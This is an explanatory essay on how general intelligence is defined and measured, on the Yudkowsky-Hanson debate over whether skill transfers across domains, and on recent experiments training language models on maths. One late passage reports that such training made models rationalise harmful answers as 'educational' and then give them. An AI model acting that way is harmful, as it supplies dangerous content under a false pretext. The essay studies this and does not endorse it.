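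A strong narrow tool scores very badly. Suppose describing chess takes 1,000 bits. Perfect play then adds at most 2^(−1000) to the engine's score, a decimal with about 300 zeros before its first nonzero digit, while a game that takes ten bits to describe can add up to 1/1,024. Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue with a very basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards. It usually takes the action with the best record and acts at random a tenth of the time. The basic learner ranks higher because it can exploit simple regularities almost anywhere, whereas Deep Blue can do nothing outside chess.

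That ranking seems right for breadth, but the weights have odd consequences. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on its performance in those at or below 100 bits. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that a human might not score much higher than some machine learning algorithms, because much of the brain specialises in processing information from the human senses. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

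The most serious problem is the choice of reference machine, the programming language in which we measure the length of each description. Changing the language changes every length by no more than a fixed amount, and Legg and Hutter expected the effect on highly intelligent agents to be small if the language was simple. But someone could choose a language in which a single digit sets up a game of chess. Chess would then have a weight of 1/2, and Deep Blue would score higher than the basic learner. Hutter, who had helped devise the measure, later concluded with Leike in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that it is entirely subjective.

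No program can calculate the exact score either, because no general method exists for finding the shortest description of something. Legg and Veness (2011) noted that building a test from the definition is not straightforward, and worked on a practical substitute in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

### Hernández-Orallo: two numbers instead of one

The C-Test, an earlier test by the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo, avoided part of this difficulty by also taking into account how long a program needs to run. It consists of letter series graded by complexity. For instance, "a, d, g, j" has a complexity of 9, and "c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d" has a complexity of 14. Legg and Hutter praised its formal definition as the only one they knew of that had produced a usable test, but objected that test-takers don't have to interact with anything.

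In 2021 Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed measuring capability and generality separately. They grade a collection of tasks by difficulty and plot how often a system succeeds at each level. Capability is the area under that curve. Generality is high if the system succeeds at nearly every task up to a certain difficulty and fails at nearly every harder one, and low if its successes and failures are spread across easy and hard tasks.

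Suppose there are ten domains, each with ten tasks of increasing difficulty. A chess engine completes all ten chess tasks and nothing else. A weak all-rounder completes only the easiest task in every domain. Both complete ten tasks out of a hundred, so they have the same capability, but the all-rounder has the highest possible generality and the engine has very little. Measuring capability and generality separately avoids the trade-off in the table above, where one number represented both.

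The result still depends on which tasks are included and how they are graded. If every task is about chess, the engine can count as perfectly general. Grading tasks by how hard humans find them can also make a machine's abilities look patchy just because different tasks are hard for it. For example, multiplying two ten-digit numbers is trivial for a computer but very hard for a person to do in their head.

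### Chollet: how efficiently a system learns

All these measures look at what a system can do, whereas Chollet looks at what it took to get there. He defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency over a range of tasks, taking account of three things:

- priors, the knowledge that the system started with;
- experience, the practice or data that it received;
- generalisation difficulty, meaning how far the tasks differ from what it has already met.

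If two systems start with similar knowledge and get similar practice on unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

Chollet counts priors and experience because developers can use either to raise a program's skill without making the program more intelligent. They can write the solution into the program, in which case the skill reflects their own intelligence, or they can supply more data. For example, a program could store millions of situations from a video game, each with a good response, and deal with a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With enough examples it could play extremely well, but it would have learned nothing that helps with another game. OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, had the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice and beat top human players. But when the public got to play against it, players who were not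 champions found ways to beat it reliably within days. It could also handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

Chollet disagrees with Legg and Hutter about a system that consists only of an enormous table of answers. Legg and Hutter would call it intelligent if it succeeded in a wide range of environments, no matter how it did so. Chollet sees the table as just the output of whatever process filled it in.

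A finished chess engine therefore scores close to zero on Chollet's measure, since it does not acquire new skills. The method that trained it may score higher. In Chollet's terms, the trained network is a "skill program", and the intelligent system is the procedure that generated it. AlphaZero's learning method deserves some credit for working on three games, but much less for efficiency, because it needed a huge amount of practice. Chollet wrote in 2019 that he knew of no use for AlphaZero outside board games. AlphaProof has since used an adapted version of AlphaZero's approach for formal mathematics.

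The choice of scope, the range of tasks that counts, is arbitrary. Chollet says that the value of one scope over another is "entirely subjective", and chooses the range of human experience. He compares intelligence with physical fitness. A fit person can climb mountains, swim across lakes and play basketball, none of which the human body evolved for, but nobody is fit enough to survive on the surface of Venus. A fair comparison between people and machines would also have to control for what humans know from birth, which on one theory includes basic ideas about objects, agents, small numbers and geometry.

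Chollet's ARC benchmarks apply the definition to puzzles that are meant to be easy for humans and hard to memorise. The results provide some support for counting resources, because systems with similar accuracy on the puzzles differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). But test designers have to choose which resource to count. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) counts the moves a system needs to solve an environment it has never seen before, and uses human performance as the standard. Moves can be counted for both people and machines, but a system could make very few moves and use a vast amount of computation between them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the broader concern that the benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle, which would make success on it another narrow skill.

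### Why there can be general reasoners at all

According to Wolpert and Macready's no-free-lunch theorems, no search method beats any other on average over all possible problems. For example, suppose a searcher can open two of four boxes in a row, each of which may or may not contain a prize. If all 16 possible arrangements are equally likely, opening one box gives no clue about the others. Every method therefore finds one prize on average, whether the searcher looks next to a prize, looks as far from it as possible, or ignores what the first box contained.

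Now suppose the prizes always come in a pair, either in the first two boxes or in the last two, with equal chances. A searcher who opens box 1, then box 2 if there was a prize and box 3 if there was not, finds an average of 1.5 prizes. Someone who always opens boxes 1 and 3 still finds one. A searcher who opens box 1, then box 3 if there was a prize and box 2 if there was not, averages only 0.5. The first method does best because the prizes are paired, and it would do worse than the other two in some other arrangements.

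The real world has regularities, so it is much more like the second case than the first. Legg and Hutter give essentially this reply to critics who say the theorems rule out universal intelligence. Their measure gives simpler environments more weight, so it does not treat all problems as equally likely.

The theorems limit what "general" can mean. A general reasoner must rely on some assumptions about the world, and it will do badly where they fail. Chollet explains that humans, for example, are very good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map. When asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest methods, which is to go to the farthest unvisited point each time. The two problems are mathematically similar, but only the first resembles navigation. General reasoners are therefore possible, but the theorems provide no evidence about how easily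 training in one domain produces one.

### Does intelligence need its own preferences?

Optimisation power needs a ranking of outcomes, but the ranking could be someone else's. An early reader of Yudkowsky's definition imagined a machine that spends a little time with a user, works out what they want, and recommends a nearly ideal course of action. It would be odd to deny that this machine is intelligent, even though it does not steer the future towards any goal of its own.

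None of the formal measures requires the system to set its own goals. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the goal comes from the rewards that the environment sends. They considered whether an agent could be intelligent without any objective, and answered that its intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequences. That is a reason to give the agent a goal during the test, which an examiner can do. Legg and Hutter also saw a problem with letting an agent control its own rewards, because a perfect agent could give itself the maximum all the time.

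Hernández-Orallo's curves record success at tasks someone else chose. Chollet assumes for his definition that a system aims to produce skilled programs, and does not try to model why. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that Chollet's definition leaves open whether performing tasks on request is enough.

So a system could do well on any of these measures while pursuing only the ends that people give it. However, it may take very little to turn such a system into an agent. Yudkowsky describes a system that can accurately answer which actions would lead to the most paperclips. Someone who connects it to machinery that carries out its answers has built an agent that pursues paperclips, and better answers make the agent more powerful. The argument shows that great ability can go with almost any goal, including one that its builders add at the last moment, but not that a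 system will develop a goal of its own as its ability grows.

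## Why learning one task may bring the ability to do others

A chess engine's skill applies only to chess, but people use abilities from one field in another. Yudkowsky and others expect sufficiently strong AI systems to do the same, because they think tasks that look very different may require the same underlying skills. A system that became good enough at one task would then already have much of what it needed for the others.

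### The shared-machinery argument

Yudkowsky gave a short version of this argument in his September 2021 conversation with Richard Ngo. Spelled out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Hard tasks contain many sub-problems, and tasks that look unlike each other have a lot of these in common.
2. A learner under enough pressure to do well finds methods for the sub-problems, and it usually comes across methods that work for many of them before it comes across a separate method for each.
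3. A method that solves a sub-problem in one task also solves it in another.
4. Therefore, a learner that becomes good enough at one hard task gains much of the ability to do others, including some it has never practised.

One such sub-problem is working out what caused an observation, as a physicist does with an odd reading or a mechanic with an odd noise. Another is splitting a large goal into smaller ones, as mathematicians do when they prove minor theorems on the way to a major one. In the conversation, Yudkowsky added that even a manual task like chipping flint handaxes could lead to very broad abilities if someone learned to do it in a very general way. That condition may well not be met, because a learner can also pick up the task in a narrow way.

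Yudkowsky's best-known illustration is a system that has only ever driven red cars. It will also be able to drive blue ones, because steering, braking and reading the road don't depend on the car's colour. Its developers could try to train it to refuse blue cars, but if it drives red cars excellently, leaving blue cars out of its training won't be enough to make it unable to drive them. The system may never drive a blue car or need to for its work, but Yudkowsky's point is that it could if something directed it to.

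Hardly anyone would dispute the car example, since driving a red car and driving a blue one involve all the same sub-problems. The tasks people argue about share only some. A car driver who switches to lorries already knows the traffic rules, but has to learn about longer braking distances and trailers that cut corners. Much less carries over to flying a plane. The example therefore supports the third premise but assumes the first. It doesn't show whether proving theorems and persuading people share as much as driving two cars of different colours, or as little as driving a car and flying a plane.

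Yudkowsky cites the human brain as evidence that distant tasks overlap. It has regions for vision and for controlling movement, but no region for designing cars, so people must design cars with faculties that evolved for something else. Soares, who moderated the 2021 conversation, makes the same point about the Moon landing, which humanity achieved without many generations in which the worst rocket engineers died out.

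Yudkowsky remembers using the car-design argument against Robin Hanson in 2008. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on Foom*, a 2023 review of the two men's predictions, reports that searching the published debate for words such as "car" and "cortex" did not turn it up. Yudkowsky did make a similar argument there, that a machine could hardly do biology research at a roughly human level without a mind behind it that could learn many other jobs, just as no global economy could make toasters but be unable to make dishwashers. He made an exception for chess because of Deep Blue.

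### Hanson and Yudkowsky on where ability comes from

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts the two exchanged in late 2008 and the transcript of their in-person debate in 2011. They mainly disagreed about "foom", the idea that a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it would leave the rest of the world behind. This was partly because they disagreed about where ability comes from. Yudkowsky thought it comes mostly from a few general methods, which he called architecture, while Hanson thought it comes mostly from a great deal of specific knowledge, which he called content.

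Hanson relied partly on the experience of Douglas Lenat, who in the 1980s built Eurisko, a program that could improve its own methods. Lenat concluded that AI systems learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. His next project, Cyc, was a huge database of everyday facts that people entered by hand as logical statements. Lenat hoped Cyc would eventually know enough to read and learn for itself. Hanson found this reasonable. He compared minds to cities, which work well because people have got many details right over a long time, so nobody expects a brilliant theory of cities to suddenly produce a new city far better than New York.

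Yudkowsky thought Cyc was hopeless, and suggested testing a program by replacing every English name inside it with a random label and seeing what it could still do. Deep Blue would play as well as before. Cyc might still be able to count and check some simple logic, but the rest of its "knowledge" had meant something only to the people reading it. Hanson objected that if someone replaced every word a person heard or spoke with a random label, that person could no longer hold a conversation either.

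Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about why humans can do so much more than chimpanzees. Yudkowsky noted that the human brain is only about three times larger than one would expect for a primate of our size, and has much the same overall structure as a chimpanzee's. He took this to mean that a fairly small change in design can open up a vast range of abilities. Hanson thought the more obvious explanation was language, which allowed people to pass on what they had learned and build on it. Yudkowsky replied that chimpanzees raised among humans still do not become scientists. Kanzi, probably the most famous ape raised this way, learned a surprising amount by watching researchers teach his mother, but never went on to do science. The two explanations are hard to separate, because a culture can only accumulate knowledge if its members have brains that can absorb it.

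By 2011, Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed partly about words. Hanson said that if a mind's architecture consisted of a million small pieces, he would call it content. The remaining disagreement was about how many insights AI still needed. Yudkowsky thought that about ten might separate the AI of the time from human-level AI, whereas Hanson expected progress to need thousands of small ones.

If Yudkowsky was right, training that happened to produce the few important methods would bring ability in many fields at once. On Hanson's view, a system would have to learn most fields one by one, though there is still room for some transfer. Lenat's lesson was that the more a system knows, the faster it learns, so a system that had mastered chemistry should at least learn biology faster.

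### How the two sides read later systems

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind announced in 2017, learned only from games against itself. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted it as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. It had one neural network where earlier versions had two, and it passed human level within three days without using centuries of human knowledge about Go. Hanson replied that this was only a small piece of evidence, because he had always accepted that narrow tools could improve quickly without much content. He seems to have been right, since the program showed that a simple method can master Go but not that mastering Go helps with other tasks.

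GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, was a bigger problem for Hanson's view because it could do many different kinds of task. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that Hanson had not expected something like GPT-3 to exist, because he thought AI would need separate training in many domains. GPT-3 also went further than Yudkowsky himself had argued in 2008, with a simpler design and broader abilities. Yudkowsky has called it a very unpleasant surprise that systems start to generalise with so little architectural complexity.

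Even so, Yudkowsky saw GPT-3 as an interaction between huge numbers of memorised shallow patterns, rather than a mind with general methods. Later in the conversation with Ngo, he said he was not convinced that a version with 300 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) would perform as well as a human. That is about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3 had. Language models have since become far more capable than GPT-3, but developers changed the training as well as the scale, so the improvement is not a clean test of his doubt.

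In the blog post *Foom Update*, Hanson accepted that recent systems with relatively simple architectures had achieved strong results on an "impressively wide range of tasks". He also accepted that architecture substantially influenced how well they performed, though not obviously more than in earlier AI. But he thought truly advanced AI was still a long way off, so the features of these systems were only weak evidence about it.

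*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on Foom* judges that Yudkowsky was clearly right about Cyc, since language models do far more than Cyc without needing to import its facts. It also judges that Hanson was right that computing power would matter enormously, and that AI designs would converge and make it easier to share improvements. The review leaves open who was right about simple architectures and the value of human knowledge. Some readers thought this was too kind to Hanson, because his admiration for Cyc suggested to them that he expected each skill to need its own engineering.

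Language models don't seem to fit either side of the debate over method and content well. Their learning method is simple and general, as Yudkowsky would have hoped, but they also need an enormous amount of human content, which they learn from text rather than from facts entered by hand. This makes them weaker evidence for the shared-machinery argument than they first appear. Predicting the next token is nominally one task, but the text covers cookery, law, chemistry and almost everything else people write about. A model that can do many things after this training may have found methods that work across domains, or it may just have learned about many domains.

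### Deep and shallow patterns

Ngo and Yudkowsky both described ways of solving problems as "deep" or "shallow". A deep pattern still works when the details change, while a shallow one works only on cases close to those in training. A simple test from their conversation is to give the system an example slightly outside its training data and see whether it fails. Yudkowsky would have liked to predict that GPT-4, which did not exist yet, might learn to calculate 27 × 18 but not the area of a rectangle 27 metres by 18. He admitted that Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code, had already shown that these two abilities were very close together.

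Multiplication also shows when each kind of pattern is useful. There are 90 two-digit numbers, so a table of all their products has 8,100 entries, which a computer can easily store. A table for ten-digit numbers would need about 8 × 10¹⁹ entries. Long multiplication handles both cases with the products of single digits and a few rules about place and carrying. Memorising is the easier solution for a learner that only ever sees the same 50 problems, but it does not help one that sees new problems all the time.

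A similar calculation applies to whole tasks. Suppose a general method takes up 1,000 units of a system's memory, plus 50 for every kind of task it handles, while a separate method for one kind of task takes up 250.

| Kinds of task | Separate methods | General method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 1,050 |
| 5 | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| 20 | 5,000 | 2,000 |

For one kind of task, the general method takes more memory than a separate method would. For five, it takes the same amount as five separate methods, and for twenty, less than half as much as twenty. A learner with limited memory should therefore be more likely to find a shared method when its training is varied. With unlimited memory, it could store all the separate methods and do just as well on the tasks it had practised. A single task can also provide the variety if it has enough different sub-problems.

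Yudkowsky's comparison of a book of regulations with a hunter-gatherer is about memory too. Reality is complicated, so even a simple goal can require very different actions in different circumstances. A rulebook that worked would need an unmanageable number of rules of the form "if you observe this, do that". A hunter-gatherer can manage without one by predicting the results of different actions.

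How much searching a system can do also matters. A chess engine can make up for rough judgement of each position by examining millions of them before it moves. Yudkowsky thought that a theorem prover might succeed in a similar way, by combining a vast store of shallow patterns with a very deep search, without ever understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. This works best when each attempt takes little time or material and is easy to check. An engineer who can build only one bridge needs a method that is good at choosing designs before construction.

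Training is a kind of search, and it may stop before it finds a general method. If shallow patterns already get nearly full marks, there is little pressure to find anything better. Ngo imagined a system trained on scientific experiments that last a few hours or days. It might reason very well over that period but lose track of what it was doing after a month, because training had never rewarded a longer memory. Yudkowsky replied that Transformer-XL, a language model, had trained on stretches of about 380 tokens, as he recalled, and then coped with about 4,000. Ngo was not surprised by a tenfold increase, and thought a hundredfold one would probably come eventually. Both accepted that some abilities extend beyond the conditions they were trained in, but they still disagreed about how far.

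### Training on games and training on text

The game-playing systems of the late 2010s informally tested the idea that a hard enough task produces general ability. In *The AI revolution is here. Will the economy survive the transition?*, by Burry, Clark and colleagues, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark recalls that in 2017 most people expected general AI to come from training a blank agent on harder and harder tasks. Projects on games such as Go and Dota 2 were part of that effort. They produced agents that were superhuman at the tasks they had trained on, but not general intelligence.

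This is a problem for the shared-machinery argument. Dota 2 requires teamwork, planning and decisions based on incomplete information, which all sound useful elsewhere, and the pressure to do well was intense. The agents may have had so much practice that they could succeed using patterns specific to the game. Alternatively, they may have had no way to show what else they could do. A network that receives only the state of a Dota 2 match and outputs only moves in it cannot attempt a bookkeeping problem, even if some of its methods would help.

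Text avoids the second difficulty, because the same format can describe a chess position, a tax return or a broken engine. Clark describes how developers switched to pretraining on huge collections of data, which produced general-purpose systems. They relied on the transformer, a network design that made pretraining much more efficient, and on scaling laws, which relate a model's abilities to the amount of data and computing power used to train it.

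Developers have since gone back to building agents, this time starting from pretrained models. For example, DeepMind's SIMA 2, which explores three-dimensional virtual environments, is built on Gemini, and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code also gets its underlying abilities from a large pretrained model. So a broadly trained model can be the basis for a specialised agent, while agents trained only on games did not become broad ones. This fits the prediction that variety matters, but the broad models also had far more domains to learn from directly. Experiments that control what a model sees in training would be needed to separate the effect of better methods from that of wider coverage.

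### How much the human case proves

Yudkowsky told Ngo that people who don't know how theorem proving works will imagine that the abilities involved are more separate than they are. Ngo replied that ignorance can also have the opposite effect, because we tend to lump different human abilities together when we don't know what produces them. Yudkowsky agreed and said, as an example, that someone who knew nothing about eyes, ears or the brain regions behind them would be much more inclined to assume that any creature able to see could also hear. Both biases seem real, so pointing out one of them settles little without some knowledge of the mechanisms.

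A reader of the conversation found a different problem with the evidence from humans. Evolution never selected people for proving theorems, so they have to do mathematics with faculties that evolved for other purposes. We would see this reuse whether or not mathematics requires general faculties, so it doesn't show that every system that can do mathematics can also do the other things people do. A pocket calculator, for example, does arithmetic without any of the faculties that people use for it. The human case is still some evidence that mathematics and practical reasoning go together, because it shows that one kind of mind can do both.

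The direction of the transfer also matters. Humans went from a varied life of hunting, toolmaking and dealing with each other to mathematics, while the worry about a theorem prover is that it could go from mathematics to everything else. Yudkowsky thinks that transfer in one direction makes transfer in the other more plausible. But much of the breadth of human ability may have come from that varied life, which a theorem prover would not have had.

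Ngo also suggested that humans are unusually general because of a genomic bottleneck. Genes pass on very little of what parents know about the world, so every child has to learn almost all of it from scratch. Ngo thought, and Yudkowsky agreed, that if genes could carry more, people would be much worse at new tasks, because they would not have needed to become such good learners. Developers can copy a trained network with everything it has learned, so this limit doesn't apply to AI systems. If the bottleneck was important, AI systems trained in the usual way may turn out less general than humans with similar skills.

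Wentworth, the researcher who related utility to description length, doubts that the bottleneck had this effect, because most of the human genome is junk, which suggests that it had plenty of room for more useful information. Another commenter objected that junk needs no upkeep, whereas natural selection has to protect every useful gene against harmful mutations. Wentworth agreed that useful genes need this protection, but replied that the amount needed per gene is fixed. It does not rise as the genome stores more, so it does not create a bottleneck.

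Wentworth also suggested why learners might find compact methods even when they have spare memory. Suppose a network has 30 switches, and one good solution depends on the positions of 10 of them while another depends on 20. The first leaves 20 switches free, so it works in about a million arrangements (2²⁰), but the second works in only 1,024 (2¹⁰). A random search is therefore about a thousand times more likely to find the first. Real training does not search at random, but Wentworth expects it to favour solutions that leave more of the network free for much the same reason. If so, one of Ngo's reasons for expecting machines to be narrower than humans is much weaker.

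### Soares on capabilities that generalise

In 2022 Soares argued that the capabilities of AI systems will generalise further than their alignment, meaning how well their aims match what people want. His claim about capabilities is a stronger version of the shared-machinery argument. He thinks that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, because a simple logical structure lies behind them. The laws of arithmetic, for example, lie behind every fact about adding up and sharing out apples. Soares compares good capabilities to a well that systems slide into from many starting points. He expects that at some point a system will start to work well in fields far outside its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology.

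Intensive training on one task does not always produce general reasoning ability, since Go programs were trained intensively without developing it. A system that did learn to reason generally would still have to get the facts of bioengineering from text or experiments. That may be less of an obstacle for models already trained on much of the literature.

Soares presents this as a summary of his view more than an argument for it, and describes the rise of humans as the only real example. He says a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could seeing AI pass certain levels of capability without its abilities suddenly spreading to new fields. He does not say which levels, but hopes he would recognise them.

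## Experiments on transfer between domains

To test whether ability spreads, researchers can train a copy of a model on a single domain and compare it with a copy without that training on tests from other domains. Many teams have done this since 2025, mostly training on mathematics because a computer can check the answers. Most of the experiments below used small versions of Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They usually started from a "base" model, which has had only pretraining.

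### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, which has about 14 billion parameters, on the same set of maths problems. One copy went through reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer. Another learned by imitation (supervised fine-tuning), practising word for word on solutions that a larger Qwen model had written. The team kept only solutions that reached the right answer. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

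| Test | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

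Both copies of the model, one trained by reinforcement learning and the other by imitation, improved greatly at maths and planning and moderately at science. Reinforcement learning also improved programming, whereas imitation made the model worse at it and much worse at following instructions. Huan and colleagues found that imitation changed the model's outputs far more than reinforcement learning did, probably because reinforcement learning strengthens attempts the model already makes, while imitation trains it to write like another model. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also reports that reinforcement learning on maths preserved other skills better, but produced limited gains outside maths.

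Two studies from 2026 suggest that "RL generalizes, SFT memorizes", as researchers summed up results like these, is too simple. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 worked maths solutions. After one pass through the solutions, transfer was similarly weak. With eight passes, several scores outside maths fell at first, then recovered and passed their starting points. By the end, programming had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% and science from 44.1% to 63.3%. A smaller, 8-billion-parameter model gained only two points in programming.

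Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, pointed out that the usual comparison gives imitation less data. In their experiment, the copy of Qwen2.5-7B trained by reinforcement learning made eight attempts at each maths problem, but the copy trained by imitation saw only one solution. When the imitation-trained copy was given as many attempts to learn from, about 138,000 including wrong ones, it did about as well on general reasoning as the reinforcement-trained copy. It did better still when 90% of the attempts came from the reinforcement-trained copy and 10% from a stronger model. So the amount of training and the source of the solutions seem to explain much of the difference between the two methods.

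Ren and colleagues also tested what carries over by training a model on long worked solutions to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model's programming score rose from 37.5% to 43.8% and its science score from 44.1% to 53.0%. Training on solutions to varied maths problems, with the long reasoning removed and only the tidy final version left, helped less, with scores of 40.3% and 48.3%. Countdown involves little mathematics beyond arithmetic, so the model probably gained general habits, such as checking a step and going back when an approach fails. This is some of the best experimental support for the shared-machinery argument, though weaker models mostly copied the length of the reasoning without the benefit.

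The same training made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. They would give an excuse in their reasoning, such as that the information was for educational purposes, and then provide the harmful answer. Safety fell much less in models trained on the short solutions. Training on maths can therefore change what a model tends to do as well as what it can do, although complying more readily is very different from having goals of its own.

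### Transfer is stronger in some directions

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, used reinforcement learning to train copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 problems from one of four domains. The logic problems were about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Each row of this table shows how many percentage points a copy gained on the four tests:

| Trained on | Maths | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
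|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on anything improved the model's maths, and logic problems helped almost as much as maths problems did. But hardly anything except logic problems made the model good at logic. Training on a new domain could also damage an old skill. A copy trained on science scored 38% on the science test, then only 25% after training on maths. A copy trained on maths first and then science scored 41%.

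For *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from each of six domains. Scores in maths, programming and science improved with training in other domains. Scores in logic, questions about tables, and "simulation", which included predicting a program's output, improved mainly with training on problems of the same kind. Within a domain, training in other domains raised scores more on easy tests than on hard ones. Models trained on a mixture of all six domains generally did at least as well on each test as models trained only on the matching domain.

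Training on maths can raise or lower a model's programming scores. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), Li, Pan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 maths problems with reinforcement learning. Its average on two puzzle tests rose from 9% to 24%, but its average on two sets of short programming tasks fell from 67% to 61%, with a rise from 70% to 82% on HumanEval and a fall from 65% to 39% on MBPP. When trained on Countdown instead, the model scored only 24% on HumanEval. But in *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026), reinforcement learning on maths raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 59% to 83% on HumanEval and from 44% to 61% on MBPP.

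Some of these changes probably reflect the layout of answers more than ability. Li and colleagues found that scores dropped sharply when the test used a different template from the training. In Hou and colleagues' study, the untrained model scored 9.2% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question. It scored 45.7% after reinforcement learning, but 1.1% when trained to imitate a stronger model instead. Guessing would score about 10%, so the 1.1% suggests that the marking program often couldn't find a usable answer.

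Starting scores also vary between studies, even for the same model. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, Yang and colleagues measured about 40% for Qwen3-4B-Base before training, while Yin and colleagues measured 72%. Maths training then added 26 points in Yang's study and 8 in Yin's. Much of the larger gain could come from the model learning to format its answers correctly. Yin and colleagues checked for this in their own experiment and found that wrong reasoning fell from 26.6% of answers to 19.6%, while correct reasoning with a badly formatted answer fell only from 1.8% to 0.6%. Most of their gain therefore came from better reasoning.

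### Drawing out abilities or creating them

A bigger difficulty is that all these models knew a great deal before the experiments began. Qwen2.5, for example, was pretrained on 18 trillion tokens. Maths training may therefore draw out abilities that a model already has. Suppose a pupil knows plenty of history and chemistry but rushes through every exam. A maths teacher who gets the pupil to slow down and check each answer may raise their marks in maths, history and chemistry without teaching them any history. The habit of checking does carry over, and it can be very useful, but it can't supply knowledge or methods the model never had.

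Yang and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues both suspect that this explains their results, because the domains that benefited most from outside training were probably the most common in pretraining. In *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (2025), training on only 817 worked maths problems improved a 32-billion-parameter model on general reasoning tasks and made its answers in other domains much longer. So few examples can hardly have taught the model much about those domains, and probably led it to reason at greater length about what it already knew.

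Cheng and colleagues describe earlier research in which some models improved at maths after training with random rewards or with rewards for wrong answers. Others improved after training on a single problem. Random rewards contain no information about maths, so the ability must have come from somewhere else. These effects are strong in Qwen models and much weaker in some other families, which is a reason for caution about a literature that relies so heavily on them.

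Giving a model many attempts at each problem can help show whether training added a new ability or made an existing one more reliable. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, its chance of at least one success in 64 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%. Training that raises its success rate to 60% makes it far more useful, but the model could already solve the problem. If a model fails a huge number of attempts before training and succeeds afterwards, training is more likely to have added a new ability.

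Cheng and colleagues compared models trained on all six domains with the same models before that training. On the AIME maths exam, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model caught up with the trained one when each had 64 attempts. The untrained 32-billion-parameter model didn't catch up within the range they tested. Training also extended what both sizes could solve on zebra puzzles, which ask who lives in which house given a list of clues. Reinforcement learning therefore seems able both to bring out abilities a model already has and to add new ones. The test isn't conclusive, because the results also depend on how much randomness the researchers allow when the model picks each token.

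The name of a training domain can also be misleading about what a model learns. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) studied distillation, in which a student model learns from a stronger teacher's guidance on the student's own answers. Students improved at maths even when all the questions were about programming or science, because the guidance still conveyed the teacher's mathematical ability. The imitation experiments raise the same concern, because broadly trained models wrote many of the worked solutions.

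A better experiment would also control the pretraining. Researchers could pretrain two otherwise identical models, one of them without any text about a certain kind of puzzle, and then train a copy of each on maths. The test questions would have to state the puzzle's rules, since reasoning can't replace missing facts. If maths training helped both models equally on the puzzles, it would have taught them methods that work on unfamiliar puzzles. If it helped only the model that had seen such puzzles before, it would mainly have drawn out an existing ability.

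The most demanding test of transfer would train a randomly initialised network on nothing but mathematics. Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026) came close to this in *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, training such networks on about 3.2 million maths questions with worked solutions. The largest, with 14 billion parameters, scored 42% on AIME 2024 and zero on programming tests. A pretrained network given the same training scored 60% on AIME 2024. Networks trained only on programming solutions reached 51% on one programming test and scored zero on maths.

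These results are weaker evidence that mathematical ability stays narrow than they appear, because the pretrained networks failed in almost the same way. The pretrained 14-billion-parameter model solved about 6% of the problems on one programming test before maths training and none afterwards. It almost certainly still had some knowledge of programming, but after 50,000 training steps on maths solutions it may have stopped producing Python programs in the layout the test required. Ren and colleagues trained their model for only 640 steps, and it became better at programming.

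Even this experiment did not train strictly on maths alone, because pretrained models had written the solutions in ordinary English, with remarks about checking and trying again. It also left out reinforcement learning, which needs a model that already gets some answers right. AlphaProof, which was pretrained on code and mathematical text, can't be used to test transfer fairly either, because it can only output Lean tactics. It remains unclear what a strong reasoner trained only on maths could do in other domains if it were tested fairly.

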